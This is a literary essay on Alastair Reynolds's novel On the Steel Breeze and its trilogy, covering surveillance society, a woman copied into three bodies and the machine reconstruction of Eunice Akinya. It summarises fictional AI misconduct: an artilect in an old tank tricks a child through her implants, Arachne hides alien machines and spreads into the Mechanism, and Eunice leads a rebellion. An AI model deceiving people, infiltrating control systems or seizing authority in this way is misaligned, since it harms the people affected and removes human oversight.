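# Arachne and the machine Eunice in Alastair Reynolds's On the Steel Breeze

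## The novel and the world it describes

*On the Steel Breeze* is a science fiction novel by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. Gollancz published it in Britain in September 2013, and Ace published an American edition in 2014. It is the second book of the Poseidon's Children trilogy, between *Blue Remembered Earth* (2012) and *Poseidon's Wake* (2015). The trilogy follows an African family, the Akinyas, as people spread from Earth to the planets and then towards other stars. Much of the second book concerns minds that people made, some of them by accident. Chiku Akinya paid a company to copy her, so there are three of her. Eunice is a machine that Chiku's mother modelled on Chiku's great-grandmother. Arachne is a hostile intelligence hidden in the systems that run human society.

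Reynolds has a doctorate in astrophysics and spent more than a decade with the European Space Agency in the Netherlands before writing full time, according to the book reviewer Warwick. He first planned the trilogy without villains. In an interview with the trade magazine Locus, *Alastair Reynolds The Moral Universe* (2011), he named Arthur C. Clarke's novels as his template because space itself is the adversary in them, and said he wanted "no bad guys, no cyborg factions trying to kill each other". The second book departs from that plan. Reynolds (2013) called it the "darker second movement of a symphony" on his blog ten days before publication, and described it as a sort of critique of where the first book's utopian ideas might end up after another century or two.

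### The Surveilled World

*Blue Remembered Earth* takes place in the 2160s. About eleven billion people live on Earth and in colonies as far out as the moons of the gas giants, nearly all of them in what they call the Surveilled World. Public cameras cover almost everywhere, anyone may look through them, and people's own eyes can also record. In the opening chapter of the second novel, a character says, "Everything is everyone's business in the Surveilled World" (Waterstones' free sample, *On The Steel Breeze*, 2013).

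The society in the novels relies mainly on two systems, the aug and the Mechanism, which reviewers sometimes confuse. For example, Deighton (2014), in *On The Steel Breeze by Alastair Reynolds*, calls the aug the controlling agency of this society, but the Mechanism has that role.

The aug is a layer of data that people reach through implants in their heads. In the second chapter of *Blue Remembered Earth*, Chiku's uncle Geoffrey, a biologist who studies elephants, looks up at night and sees names and corporate symbols over the orbiting stations. The Moon appears in red, green and yellow, one colour for each national sector, until he dismisses the layer. Flying over a herd the next morning, he counts eleven elephants, then ten, then gives up and lets the aug count and name them. The aug also translates. At a bank on the Moon, an employee who speaks no Swahili talks to him without difficulty.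 When they are about to walk out of range, they have to work out which languages they share, and they settle on English.

Comeau (2012), in *The Mechanism*, an essay on the first novel, describes the Mechanism as a set of algorithms that monitor the data people generate and intervene when the signals indicate that a certain act is under way or about to happen. When Geoffrey gets angry enough to hit someone, an instant, disabling headache stops him. The system logs the incident, and he can then expect a visit from a risk-assessment team. Watching a man struggle with officials at a border post, Geoffrey reflects that anywhere else the Mechanism's "direct neural intervention" would already have dropped the man to the floor. Everyone also goes through Mandatory Enhancement screening at birth, and the enhancements, as Warwick describes them, dampen physical aggression. By 2162 the world has no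 police forces, and the demolition of the last jail, in Mexico, is a passing item in the news.

Comeau quotes a speech in which Eunice traces people's acceptance of the Mechanism, a set of algorithms, to the climate crisis of the twenty-first century. Africa felt the changing weather early, forced migrations followed, and the pieces of a global surveillance network grew into one system. This was the first time, she recalls, that "we devolved absolute authority to the Mechanism". She calls the result a totalitarian state, but "a benign, kindly dictatorship" that lets people do most things "except suffer accidents and commit crimes". Much of the trouble in the second novel comes from something else gaining the Mechanism's authority.

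The first book shows well how people drop small precautions once they live this way. In the third chapter of Gollancz's *Blue Remembered Earth*, Geoffrey goes to the Moon to open his late grandmother's safe-deposit box. He supposes that the bank keeps the vault's perhaps two hundred boxes as a tedious obligation to its older clients, since theft has become virtually impossible. Even the vault has cameras, and although they are not public, the bank would give the pictures to an investigation. The roof of the family house has no barrier and none of the hidden devices that would catch a falling person elsewhere. Geoffrey very nearly topples off it while staring up at a labelled point of light. Out among the elephants, he relies on the aug to warn him if the situation changes, though he still beats the ground with a branch as he walks so as not to startle them. When a man approaches through the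 bush, the aug gives no warning. The matriarch of the herd notices the man first, and for a moment Geoffrey is standing among ten frightened elephants.

The Descrutinised Zone, a settlement on the far side of the Moon, has opted out. The aug fades out there, and officials deport visitors who smuggle in recording devices. Geoffrey's sister Sunday, an artist, lives in the Zone and criticises the world he comes from. She tells him that its people have "engineered criminality out of society" and wishes them luck with the long-term consequences. She argues that the genes behind what people loosely label criminality may also contribute to creativity and the urge to test social boundaries, and that a low level of crime may make a society more resilient. Clinics in the Zone will partly reverse the Mandatory Enhancements for people who want that. Geoffrey shrugs and replies, "Locksmiths find another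 line of work." A few minutes later he reaches into his pocket for his hat and realises that somebody has stolen it, which he finds novel and rather thrilling.

Sunday is guessing about the genetics and offers no evidence. Her point about time is harder to dismiss. She is thinking in centuries, and the second novel, *On the Steel Breeze* (2013), opens two centuries later. By then the Zone has fallen, which Reynolds mentions almost in passing in the second chapter. The merfolk, people altered to live in the sea, are still partly outside the system, though one of them complains that its influence reaches further into their realm than they would like.

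Reynolds was ambivalent about universal surveillance. When the interviewer in Lightspeed's *Alastair Reynolds* (2012) asked whether he would advocate it, he said he could see lots of positives. If everybody carried a tag, a child could not wander away from home and come to harm, and lots of crimes would disappear. But he also had concerns about civil liberties, personal freedom and privacy. Thinking of British street cameras, he said it was too soon to tell whether they would lead to a police state or to a safer society that people gradually came to accept. He included the lunar zone because he saw very little way to explore such a heavily watched society without a counterpoint, and a pocket of the Moon that took the opposite approach gave him a plausible way to stage the debate.

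### Artilects and the "death machine"

The wandering child is an odd example for him to have picked, because the first novel, *Blue Remembered Earth*, opens with two children who wander away from home, and one of them comes to harm. In the prologue, Sunday and Geoffrey are exploring the bush near the family house in East Africa. Geoffrey reassures himself that the Mechanism will be watching them. Sunday hears a boy calling for help, but Geoffrey doesn't. She follows the voice to a slope washed away by the rains, where a large metal object sticks out of the earth. Geoffrey recognises it from a book as a tank. Sunday climbs on to it and knocks. Ripples of colour race across the armour, her head begins to hurt, and she falls off and has a seizure. Geoffrey calls the household, and Memphis, the housekeeper, talks him through pressing two red buttons on the cuff Sunday wears. This shuts down the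 machines in her head, and the seizure stops.

When Memphis arrives, he explains that there never was a boy. The tank is left over from one of Africa's last wars and contains an artilect, the novels' word for an artificial intellect. The artilect sensed the implants in Sunday's head, worked out how to talk to them, and made her think that someone was calling. It could not reach Geoffrey, who was too young to have implants. The tracking let Memphis see at once where the children were, but it did not protect Sunday, because the attack came through her implants, the same kind of device people use to reach the aug.

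Geoffrey asks how something so old could trick machines so new. Memphis answers that very old things are sometimes cleverer, or at least slyer: "That is why they are forbidden, or at least very carefully controlled." The qualification matters because robots are legal and everywhere, with companies running enormous numbers of them in the asteroid belt. The restriction is on how intelligent a machine may be. Jitendra Gupta, Sunday's partner and later Chiku's father, works on experimental robotics. He tells Geoffrey over dinner that creating human-level artilects is "a fairly major no-no, even now", but he hopes to create them all the same. Plexus, the company that pays him, has no official programme to do this, but he says that unofficially it is a different matter. People with money and access to the right executive are therefore already working around the ban.

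Jitendra defends the tank by saying that it was a military intelligence, built to be spiteful, and "wasn't smart enough to have a conscience". He argues that cleverer artilects could work alongside people as equals, and that the obvious place to begin is the human mind, a thinking machine that already exists. He assumes throughout that enough intelligence brings a conscience, but gives no reason to believe this. Geoffrey tells him that he sounds no less scary than he did five minutes earlier. Jitendra also expects that in a thousand years the difference between people and machines will seem about as relevant as the one between Protestants and Catholics. When the Lightspeed interviewer raised this line, Reynolds called it flippant, but he said the trilogy was heading towards a gradual convergence of people and machines.

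### The plot of *On the Steel Breeze*

The second novel begins in Lisbon, in 2365 according to The Wertzone's *On the Steel Breeze by Alastair Reynolds* (2013). People now live for centuries, and Chiku is about two hundred. Of her three selves, Chiku Red has gone after Eunice's drifting spacecraft and Chiku Yellow has stayed on Earth. Chiku Green is aboard *Zanzibar*, one of the holoships, hollowed-out asteroids that carry colonists between the stars. *Zanzibar* is bound for Crucible, a planet about 150 years away. A telescope array called Ocular has discovered a vast alien structure there, the Mandala.

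In a teaser passage that Reynolds (2013) posted on his blog before publication, the holoships cruise at just under 13 per cent of the speed of light. Their engines cannot slow them enough to stop at Crucible. Better engines need new physics, but the convoy's politicians have forbidden the research. A researcher named Travertine goes ahead anyway, and the experiment kills hundreds of people. Meanwhile, Chiku Green finds the machine Eunice tending a herd of talking elephants in a hidden chamber.

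Chiku Green has sent a flock of data to Earth, where it haunts Chiku Yellow as a "ghost". The merfolk offer to restore contact between the two women if Chiku Yellow helps them find an old friend. The search takes her to Venus, where a disaster on a space elevator reveals that she has an enemy. The enemy is Arachne, which handles Ocular's data, has spread into the Mechanism, and is hiding the existence of the Watchkeepers, more than twenty alien machines orbiting Crucible.

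Conspirators on the holoships secretly build and launch a scout ship. Repression follows, then war between the holoships. The scouts reach Crucible and meet another version of Arachne there, and the struggle ends partly by negotiation and partly with projectiles moving at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. In the prologue, the narrator looks back on all this from Lisbon and recalls that her sister "ended the world so that the world could keep living". Flying machines have become rare by then, and people have begun to believe in gods and ghosts again.

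Skran's *On the Steel Breeze*, a review for the National Space Society, compares launching a ship that cannot stop to industrial civilisation under rising carbon dioxide, where we know we ought to stop, don't know how, and are confident that we will figure it out in time. The launch, which sounds like a plot hole, had bothered Skran before this analogy made sense of it. The comparison is good, though the holoships are worse off in one respect, because their own government has banned the work that might save them.

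### Writing and reception

The book gave Reynolds a lot of trouble. He had planned the trilogy on a logarithmic scale, with the first book spanning 100 years, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000. In *On the Steel Breeze*, a blog post on delivering the manuscript, Reynolds (2013) recalled that he had started the second book a thousand years ahead, but after months of work felt that it had drifted too far from the first. He also wanted a scene in Africa that was not set ten centuries from now. Partway through, he spent four months writing a *Doctor Who* novel, and when he came back he disliked the 100,000 words he already had. "So it was back to square one," he told a reader in the comments. In Geek Chocolate's *Alastair Reynolds*, an interview from April 2014, he recalled realising that the unfinished book was "broken, in a sense". The interviewer suggested that the second draft had changed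 the identity of the central narrating character, and Reynolds agreed that it was probably one of his more traumatic redrafts. He also returned to his old wish for a story without factions and violence. He conceded that the second book has some of both, "which is probably a failing on my part", but said he could not imagine a sufficiently engaging story without that conflict.

Reviews were mostly favourable, with some dissent. Publishers Weekly's *On the Steel Breeze* praised the book's imagination, characters and brisk pacing, Shelf Awareness' *On the Steel Breeze* (2014) admired how carefully Reynolds wove the plot threads together, and Skran expected the book to be a strong contender for a Hugo, a major science fiction award. Litten, reviewing it for New Zealand's science fiction association, found it "an adequate enough book" for a wet afternoon and was annoyed because Reynolds could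 do so much better. Deighton thought that the journeys around the solar system came close to a display of Reynolds's research and that the book never quite achieved a sense of wonder, though he allowed that he might be jaded. His sharpest complaint was that the meeting with Arachne on Crucible verged on fantasy because so little of it can be explained. Geek Native's *Man meets intelligence* recommended the book to experienced science fiction readers but similarly objected that they just have to accept the sweeping changes the intelligences make to the plot.

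## Chiku Akinya, one woman copied into three bodies

Geek Native's reviewer also admitted losing track of which Chiku the story had moved to, after reading too quickly through the "few small paragraphs" that explain why there are three of her. Those paragraphs come in the second chapter, where Mecufi, one of the merfolk, flies Chiku Yellow out over the Atlantic and recites her life story to her.

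### The procedure

According to Mecufi, Chiku grew up rich and carefree but felt empty as an adult. Her great-grandmother had opened up the solar system and her mother's generation had opened the way to the stars, which left nothing comparable for her to do. When she was fifty, a new technology matured, and she hired a firm called Quorum Binding.

The firm first grew two clones of Chiku. Within a few months they had adult bodies and her face, but they were barely conscious and had none of her memories, scars or immune history. Meanwhile, medical nanomachines stripped Chiku's own body down to a core and rebuilt its bones, muscles and nerves until nobody could distinguish it from the clones' bodies. Another wave of machines went through her brain and recorded her connectome, the detailed map of its wiring. Machines called scriptors wrote that map into both clones, giving them all her memories.

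The machines also copied parts of the clones' innate brain structure back into Chiku's head. Mecufi calls the whole process "a kind of stochastic averaging", meaning a partly random blend. The firm reversed ageing in her cells as well. So even the original Chiku came out somewhat altered, and closer to the other two than one-way copying would have left her.

All three climbed out of the vats with Chiku's memories, and none could tell from them whether she was the original. Quorum Binding did not know either. It ran the process blind because its customers wanted no sibling to have a better claim than the others.

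Reviewers often get this slightly wrong. The Wertzone calls Chiku "one of three clones", but the firm grew only two, and the third body is the one she was born with. Skran says she was rebuilt as three clones, which is easier to defend because the machines did remake the original body to match the other two. Deighton correctly counts an original and two clones, but mistakes Quorum Binding for the name of the process. Publishers Weekly makes a more important error when it says that Chiku makes clones and sends them on two voyages, which implies that the original stayed at home. Nobody in the story knows whether she did. The sisters drew lots to decide who would stay, so there is a one in three chance that Chiku Yellow, who stayed, is the original.

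### The lots

Six months after the procedure, the three women met in East Africa and flew out for a picnic under a candelabra tree. On an impulse, they decided to choose their futures by breaking loaves of bread, each with a coloured slip of paper inside. Two would take on dangerous enterprises. Each woman secretly hoped to be the third, who would stay in the solar system as a kind of insurance policy and only had to live fairly safely.

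The pale green slip meant the voyage to Crucible, and Chiku Green felt as if she were at the top of a roller coaster. The pinkish-red slip meant going after Eunice's ship, the *Winter Queen*. Chiku Red felt a sharper dread, though if she came back she wouldn't have to share her triumph with millions, as Green would. Chiku Yellow was relieved, then resentful that the other two would get all the glory.

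They had not yet adjusted to this. When they turned to a box of family heirlooms, all three reached for the lid at once and laughed. The other two then silently drew back and let Yellow open it. They shared out most of the contents but struggled to decide who should have a wooden charm that had belonged to Eunice. Yellow suggested cutting it in three, an idea they had already rejected a dozen times. They finally agreed that the charm should stay in the solar system, and Yellow put it on.

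Red had the worst odds. Yellow describes the mission in the third chapter, part of which appears in the extract from *Duplikat*, the German edition of the novel (Reynolds, 2017). Red's ship could carry one passenger, with a bare minimum of redundant systems and no backup if anything failed. It would need about sixty years to reach Eunice, and longer than that to brake, turn round and come home. The ship reported that it was approaching the *Winter Queen* and had started to wake Red, and after that no more messages reached Earth. Yellow assumes that Eunice had left defences against intruders, as she had elsewhere. Mecufi suggests that only the communications may have failed.

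### How the memory sharing failed

The three had not meant to become separate people. Each carried readers and scriptors in her head, and from time to time these machines recorded one sister's new memories and wrote them into the others. Mecufi compares them to bookkeepers who maintain identical sets of accounts. The sisters differed between updates, and each update made them match again. Reynolds had used a related idea in *House of Suns* (2008), where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*, a large clan of the central character's clones periodically reunites to share experiences.

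At first the three women shared their memories successfully. Chiku Yellow remembers their picnic three times, once from each woman's point of view, with different emotions each time.

Distance then made communication difficult. According to the Wertzone, Green is more than a dozen light-years from Earth by 2365. At the holoships' cruising speed, a question sent from Earth then takes about fourteen years to reach her, and the answer takes as long again. Mecufi says that people could just about manage delays of weeks and months, but years and decades were too much.

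Yellow also came to envy Green. Motherhood brought the two remaining sisters closer for a time. Green had a daughter, Ndege, and a son, Mposi, and Yellow had a son, Kanu. But Kanu left to join the merfolk, and after that Yellow could not bear to share any part of Green's life. Mecufi tells Yellow that she hated the idea of another version of herself having the better life, but did not hate Green, since that would have been like hating herself. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Yellow gives him little encouragement, but she does not deny it.

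In a sulk, Yellow asked Quorum Binding to exclude her from the updates, assuming she could change her mind later. The firm collapsed during the fall of the Descrutinised Zone. When its creditors went through the records, they found that the numeric code needed to undo her request was missing, so her exclusion became permanent.

Green uses the ghost to get round the block. Yellow sees a woman in black clothes and a wide-brimmed black hat reaching out to her from a crowd of tourists in Lisbon, and sees her again the next morning on a tram. The woman keeps saying something and looks more tormented each time. Mecufi explains that the data is circling the globe, undelivered. Given the distances, Green must have sent it a decade or more earlier. Once the merfolk reopen the channel, Yellow receives Green's memories and a warning that something is wrong at Crucible, an update that Skran says destroys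 her quiet life.

### Which of them is Chiku?

Hachette Australia writes in its blurb for the novel that "All three are Chiku Akinya." This cannot be true in the sense of strict identity, because identity is transitive. If Yellow is the same person as the earlier Chiku, and the earlier Chiku is the same person as Green, then Yellow is the same person as Green. But Yellow is in Lisbon while Green is light-years away on *Zanzibar*, and Yellow has one child while Green has two. No single person fits both descriptions, so at most one of the three can be the earlier Chiku.

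Perhaps exactly one of the three is Chiku. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living body can say that the woman in Chiku's old body is Chiku and that the other two are sincerely mistaken. The blind process does not refute this, because there can be an original even if nobody knows who she is. In saying that the firm could not tell which of them was "authentic", Mecufi seems to assume that one of them was. The rebuilding is a bigger difficulty for this view. If machines took apart most of the old body and then wrote some of the clones' structure into its brain, it is unclear how much of the original organism survived, and Mecufi gives no figures.

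Many philosophers prefer a psychological account, on which a person continues wherever her memories, character and intentions continue. On that account all three women have an equally good claim to be Chiku, so picking one would be arbitrary. Philosophers call this the branching problem, or fission.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a solution in his paper "Personal Identity" (1971) and developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known case, surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each of his two brothers' bodies. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, since people do survive with half a brain. But both work, and he cannot be two people, even though his relation to each of the resulting people is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure.

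Parfit concluded that we should care about Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It counts as strong when, over any day, there are at least half as many links as there are over a day in almost any actual person's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. One person can stand in Relation R to several later people. Parfit thought that identity is roughly the same relation with the extra condition that it does not branch, and he argued that this condition adds little or nothing worth wanting. If he was right, the earlier Chiku had no reason to fear the vats as she would fear death, even if, strictly speaking, none of the women who came out was her.

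Much in the novel fits this. The plan to keep one sister safe as insurance makes most sense if Chiku wants someone suitably like her to carry on, in whichever body. The three memories of the picnic are what Parfit, following the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, called quasi-memories. Yellow remembers Red's dread from the inside, although Red was the one who felt it. Because connectedness comes in degrees, Parfit can describe the sisters' slow drift without naming the day they stopped being one person.

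The Australian philosopher Mark Johnston objected in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997) that ordinary concern attaches to particular people, such as oneself, a friend or a child. Division is an abnormal case in which the usual way of tracking a person breaks down. It may then be reasonable to extend to both of the resulting people the concern one would normally have for oneself, but that does not show that identity is unimportant in the ordinary cases around which people have built their concerns.

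Yellow's behaviour supports Johnston. If Relation R were all she cared about, she should have welcomed Green's memories, which would have let her remember the voyage to Crucible and two more children from the inside. Instead, she had the memories cut off. She grieves for Kanu in particular, and she envies Green, which makes sense only if Green's life belongs to somebody else. A defender of Parfit can answer that little connected the women by then already, but only the updates could have restored the connection, and Yellow refused them while they still worked.

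The secret wish to draw the yellow slip is weaker evidence than it looks. By the time of the picnic there were already three women, each with her own future to worry about, and Parfit never claimed that Relation R would make one sister indifferent to her own danger because another was safe. Johnston's argument is also weaker here because it depends on division being a rare oddity, whereas Quorum Binding sold it to customers. In a society where anyone with enough money could order two more of themselves, people might well come to base their ordinary concerns on something other than identity.

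### "One of us again"

In *Enigma*, the German edition of the sequel *Poseidon's Wake*, two characters argue about whether the sons of two different Chikus are brothers. Kanu is playing chess on Mars in 2640 with Swift, a machine that dresses as an eighteenth-century scholar, when he mentions his brother Mposi, Green's son. Swift objects that Mposi is not really his brother. When Kanu suggests "half-brother", Swift rejects that too, because Kanu's mother died on Earth, while Mposi's mother is probably dead but may not be. This is the transitivity argument again: if one woman is dead and the other may be alive, they are two women. But their mothers were genetically indistinguishable, so even if the two men had different fathers, they are as closely related as half-brothers. Mposi also thinks of Kanu as his half-brother.

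The narrator of the prologue to *On the Steel Breeze* never gives her name, but the details point to Chiku Red. She writes that she should have died in deep space centuries ago, and that in one sense she did. She now wears the charm that Yellow put on at the picnic. She remembers very little of who she was before the accident, and her sister told her most of what she knows about the lots. Deighton reports that the merfolk reunite Yellow's consciousness with the returned Red's, but this evidently did not restore Red's memories. By Parfit's standard she has the weakest claim of the three to be the earlier Chiku, since she knows about the picnic mostly from being told, though she still writes "when I was a girl" without hesitation.

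Her opening sentence begins, "To begin with there was one of us". If the news from Crucible is true, she says, there may soon be one of them again. The evidence suggests this means that two of them will be dead. In *Duplikat* the translator, Irene Holicki, renders the phrase as "nur noch eine", only one left. By the time of the sequel, Yellow has died on Earth, and Ndege has watched an alien robot carry Green away. Penguin Random House, the sequel's American publisher, says only that Green vanished on a space expedition decades earlier. The prologue doesn't say what the news from Crucible is, but if it is that Green was lost, Red would be the last of them. The phrase could also mean that the sisters are about to merge. They have the machines for it, and Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring.

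The sentence leaves the philosophical question open because its two halves support different answers. Red counts the Chiku who existed before the procedure as "one of us", which fits the idea that each sister carries on from her. But Red also expects to be alone if the news is about a death, which would make no sense if Green and Yellow had simply been Red.

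## The machine version of Eunice Akinya

Chiku's mother, Sunday, set out to recreate her own grandmother, Eunice, using only documents and records of Eunice's life, which were less reliable than Sunday knew. Quorum Binding could copy Chiku because it had her living brain to work from.

### The woman on record

Eunice was born in January 2030, according to Comeau's chronology of the trilogy. She spent part of her childhood in a relocation facility with her mother and crash-landed on the Moon at twenty-nine. Around 2060 she found fragments from Phobos, a moon of Mars, that pointed to alien intelligence and unknown physics. Deighton credits her with the Chibesa drive, the engine that drastically raised the top speed of space travel. She had three children and made the family enormously rich.

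The Akinyas believed that Eunice came back from deep space in 2101 and shut herself away in the Winter Palace, a station orbiting the Moon. In the first chapter of *Blue Remembered Earth*, Memphis tells Geoffrey that she has died there in her sleep at 131, with only her machines for company. Geoffrey remembers her as a practical, unsentimental woman who lost interest in him and Sunday once they strayed from the family path. Memphis tells him that he is wrong about Sunday, and that Eunice meant a great deal to her.

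In fact Eunice had set off for the stars in an experimental ship of her own, as Skran recounts. Comeau dates her departure to 2101, 28 years before Geoffrey was born. When he was five or six, he received a box of carved wooden elephants as a present from her. He had wanted an aeroplane, and after a gentle reprimand he had to thank her figment, a projected image that spoke to him from the green jungle at the core of the Winter Palace. If Comeau is right, the real Eunice had been gone for more than thirty years by then, and the boy was thanking an impostor. The family seldom met her except as an image, so an imitation did not have to be very good to fool them.

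### How Sunday built the construct

Sunday, who is on the Moon, attends the scattering of Eunice's ashes through a lifelike robot she controls. In an instant, she gives it Eunice's face, with grey hair in a bun and skin like "a map of thirteen decades", and then changes it back. Geoffrey calls this very disrespectful. The robot also records the expressions and eye movements of everyone who looks at it, and its makers use them to adjust the algorithms that shape its appearance. That evening, in the second chapter from Gollancz, Sunday tells Geoffrey that there is a bit more to what she did with Eunice's face, and that it is a long-term project.

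The construct is a virtual Eunice. Wolfe (2011), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Alastair Reynolds*, says that Sunday "cobbled together" the construct from existing documents and records, and points out that it therefore cannot reveal any secret missing from them. The plot of the first novel depends on this limit. Eunice has left a trail of clues, apparently to keep her great secret from the wrong people. The construct helps Sunday and Geoffrey follow the trail, but it has no record of where it leads.

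The records probably had other gaps. Eunice lived most of her life before the Surveilled World existed. In a line Comeau quotes, Jonathan Beza, the father of her children, says the Mechanism was so primitive in 2099 that nobody called it that yet. The problem was worse after 2101, because anything Sunday took from the Winter Palace years described the impostor.

Sunday's partner Jitendra, who worked on the construct with her, has a theory about how to fill such gaps. He hopes to build minds on the free-energy principle, a real idea from neuroscience, which holds that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. In the third chapter from Gollancz, he says that researchers can already track what goes on in a mind at any resolution, but that tracking it is not the same as understanding it. Someone copying a brain could perhaps manage without that understanding,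 but Sunday needed it to work out how Eunice would have answered questions that nobody had ever asked her.

### Copying a brain and imitating a person

An upload is a mind made by copying the structure of a particular brain. Chiku's clones come close to this, except that the copies went into living brains. A good upload would preserve the person's false memories as well as things she had never told anyone, including motives she would have denied. An upload goes wrong when the tissue is damaged or the scan is too coarse to capture whatever memory depends on. The people doing the scan might never know what they had lost.

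A reconstruction like Sunday's starts from outside evidence. It can preserve a person's voice, opinions and public history, and may well remember dates better than she did. But if Eunice lied in an interview, the construct may repeat the lie and believe it. Where there is no evidence, it has to guess, and a good guess sounds just like a memory. In the first novel, "Eunice" recalls how "we" gave the Mechanism its authority, but the speaker is almost certainly the construct, which did not exist at the time.

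Researchers already build simple imitations of this kind. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a language model extensive data on individual volunteers, mainly their answers to hundreds of earlier survey questions, and had it answer new questions as each of them. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between these digital twins' answers and the volunteers' own averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The personal data helped the model tell people apart but did little to improve its predictions of exactly what a given person would say. Newer models may do better. Like the construct, these twins work from records and fill the gaps with something plausible. But they only answer questions, whereas the machine Eunice lives on for generations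 after her records end and acquires a past of her own.

Even a perfect imitation of Eunice might not have the experiences it described. Jitendra and his patron June Wing give an argument for this doubt in the third novel, according to Patterns in Randomness' blog review *Poseidon's Wake* (2025). They argue that a human brain has to integrate a limited number of pathways, and that self-awareness is a by-product. With unlimited processing power, networks that pass signals in only one direction could do the same work without awareness, and an outside observer could not tell the difference. If they are right, matching a machine to the outward evidence of Eunice's life cannot show that it is conscious.

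According to Patterns in Randomness, the construct develops further in the second novel with the help of partial neural scans from the real Eunice's remains, so it is no longer purely a reconstruction. These presumably came from her ship. In the prologue (included in Waterstones' free sample), Chiku Red confirms that she reached the drifting spacecraft and "did learn something of its contents". The scans could have given the machine things no biographer knew, though Patterns in Randomness does not say how much of Eunice they preserved.

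### The elephants on *Zanzibar*

By the time Chiku Green finds her, the construct has a robot body as close to the original Eunice as possible. She lives in a hidden chamber of *Zanzibar* big enough to fly a light aeroplane in, and looks after a herd of talking elephants with enhanced intelligence. They are called Tantors in the novels, though Deighton writes "Trantors". Tantor is also the name of the elephant in Edgar Rice Burroughs's Tarzan stories. Eunice has an obvious reason to hide, because the law forbids artilects as capable as she is. Comeau lists a force that regulates robotics, the Cognition Police.

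The first novel prepares for this partnership between species. Geoffrey has implants that can link his brain to that of Matilda, the matriarch of the herd he studies. He strengthens the link gradually, and at 25 per cent his sense of his own body starts to spread beyond his skin. Matilda then seems to shrink, and he realises that to her he is like a doll, easily broken. He gets past 40 per cent for the first time before Memphis's approach frightens her and he breaks the link. Geoffrey briefly shares some of what an elephant senses, while Sunday has to infer from the outside what her grandmother was like.

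When Geoffrey complains that Memphis should have sent a robot instead, Memphis reminds him that elephants dislike robots, because having no smell is worse to them than having the wrong one. Eunice has evidently overcome this with the Tantors, or perhaps they have grown up with her. The Tantors also need allies, since in the third novel the elephants have spacesuits but cannot put them on without help.

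Late in the second novel, Eunice leads the elephants in a rebellion on *Zanzibar*. Chiku Green is on Crucible by then and learns of the rebellion only when she taps into a feed from the ship. Gerhard, a reader on Goodreads, thought Reynolds had followed the wrong half of the story and "should have gone with the elephants". Another Goodreads reader complained that the book gives only a dull account of the confrontation after the fact, and that the Tantors get far too little attention. These complaints are about drama, but keeping it offstage also weakens the book as evidence about Eunice, because the rebellion is her best chance to use power over large numbers of people.

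### From machine to woman

After the events on Crucible, the Watchkeepers take three ambassadors aboard: Chiku Green, Eunice and a Tantor named Dakota. According to Elitist Book Reviews' *Poseidon's Wake* (2016), the Tantors who settle on Crucible are too few to sustain a population, so they mate with ordinary elephants, and over the generations their intelligence fades almost to nothing.

Then a message reaches Crucible from the star Gliese 163, where nobody thought humans had ever been. The message reads only "Send Ndege". Ndege, Chiku Green's daughter, is under house arrest because she activated the Mandala and apparently destroyed *Zanzibar*, killing hundreds of thousands of people. She is too old to travel, so her daughter Goma goes instead.

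The sender was Eunice. Deighton reports in *Poseidon's Wake by Alastair Reynolds* that she is no longer an artilect, because the Watchkeepers have restored her to human form. "Restored" is a strange word, since this Eunice had never been human; she was a machine that Sunday made in the likeness of a woman.

Goma also finds that a large part of *Zanzibar* has survived, seventy light years from where it disappeared. Dakota runs it and is now at least as intelligent as a human. She has fallen out with Eunice and banished her to a planet called Orison with six elephants who stayed loyal.

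### Does Eunice show that conflict is avoidable?

Deighton's review of the second novel treats Eunice as an example of how organisms and artilects might avoid a conflict that the Watchkeepers apparently think is inevitable. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, because an inevitable conflict should have no exceptions, and Eunice spends much of the book looking after living creatures who follow her into a rebellion.

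But the example works only if Eunice counts as a machine in the relevant sense. Her personality comes from a woman's life, and some of her memories may come from a woman's brain. Someone who believes in the conflict between machines and organisms could say that she gets on with organisms because she is one herself, except for her body. Another Goodreads reader objected that the novel makes it a ground rule of its world that people and machines are essentially opposed. If Eunice is trustworthy only because her mind is human, her example supports that rule.

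A human pattern doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The original Eunice secretly left the solar system while her family still believed she lived near the Moon. Geoffrey's cousin Lucas has an implant called an empathy shunt, which lets him turn off the brain circuits for empathy when he needs to be businesslike. Sunday says he can become "a sociopath for the day". The implant is legal, although the law forbids building a machine as clever as Lucas. Modelling a machine on a human may make its motives easier to understand, but whether those motives are good depends on the human and on what happens to the machine afterwards.

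Eunice's life on *Zanzibar* is also an easy test, because the Tantors need her and cannot threaten her, and she has few dealings with humans while she is in hiding. Her care for the herd shows that a machine can be a good guardian, but not how she would treat equals whose interests clashed with hers, or how a machine with no human model would behave in her place. The third novel comes closer to testing how she treats equals. Once Dakota is Eunice's equal and controls *Zanzibar*, their friendship breaks down, which suggests that the earlier harmony depended partly on Eunice being in charge. But Eunice has a human body when Goma meets her, so the quarrel is easier to read as an ordinary falling-out after years of living together than as a conflict between organisms and machines.

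Reynolds already thought of the boundary between people and machines as temporary when he began the trilogy. In his 2012 interview with Lightspeed, he described a "third way" between sending robots into space and sending people. Robots such as the Mars rover Curiosity have to act partly on their own because signals from Earth take so long to arrive, so engineers will keep making them smarter. People may have to become a little more like machines to survive in space, for instance by augmenting their minds. Eunice begins as software and eventually has a human body. Kanu, Chiku Yellow's son, changes partway in the other direction. In the third novel, machines on Mars bring him back from near death and leave one of their own, Swift, inside his mind.

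If everyone eventually ended up somewhere between organism and machine, it would make little sense to ask whether organisms can trust machines, though we could still ask whether Dakota can trust Eunice. The characters also want different things from convergence. Over dinner in the first novel, Jitendra sides with "the convergent intelligences that will supplant both" people and machines. Kanu wants both to survive. In a passage from *Poseidon's Wake* that a reader quotes on Goodreads, he tells Dakota that humans, merfolk, Tantors and machines must find a way to live together "with all our differences", or face oblivion.

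## Arachne, the hidden intelligence, and the loss of human control

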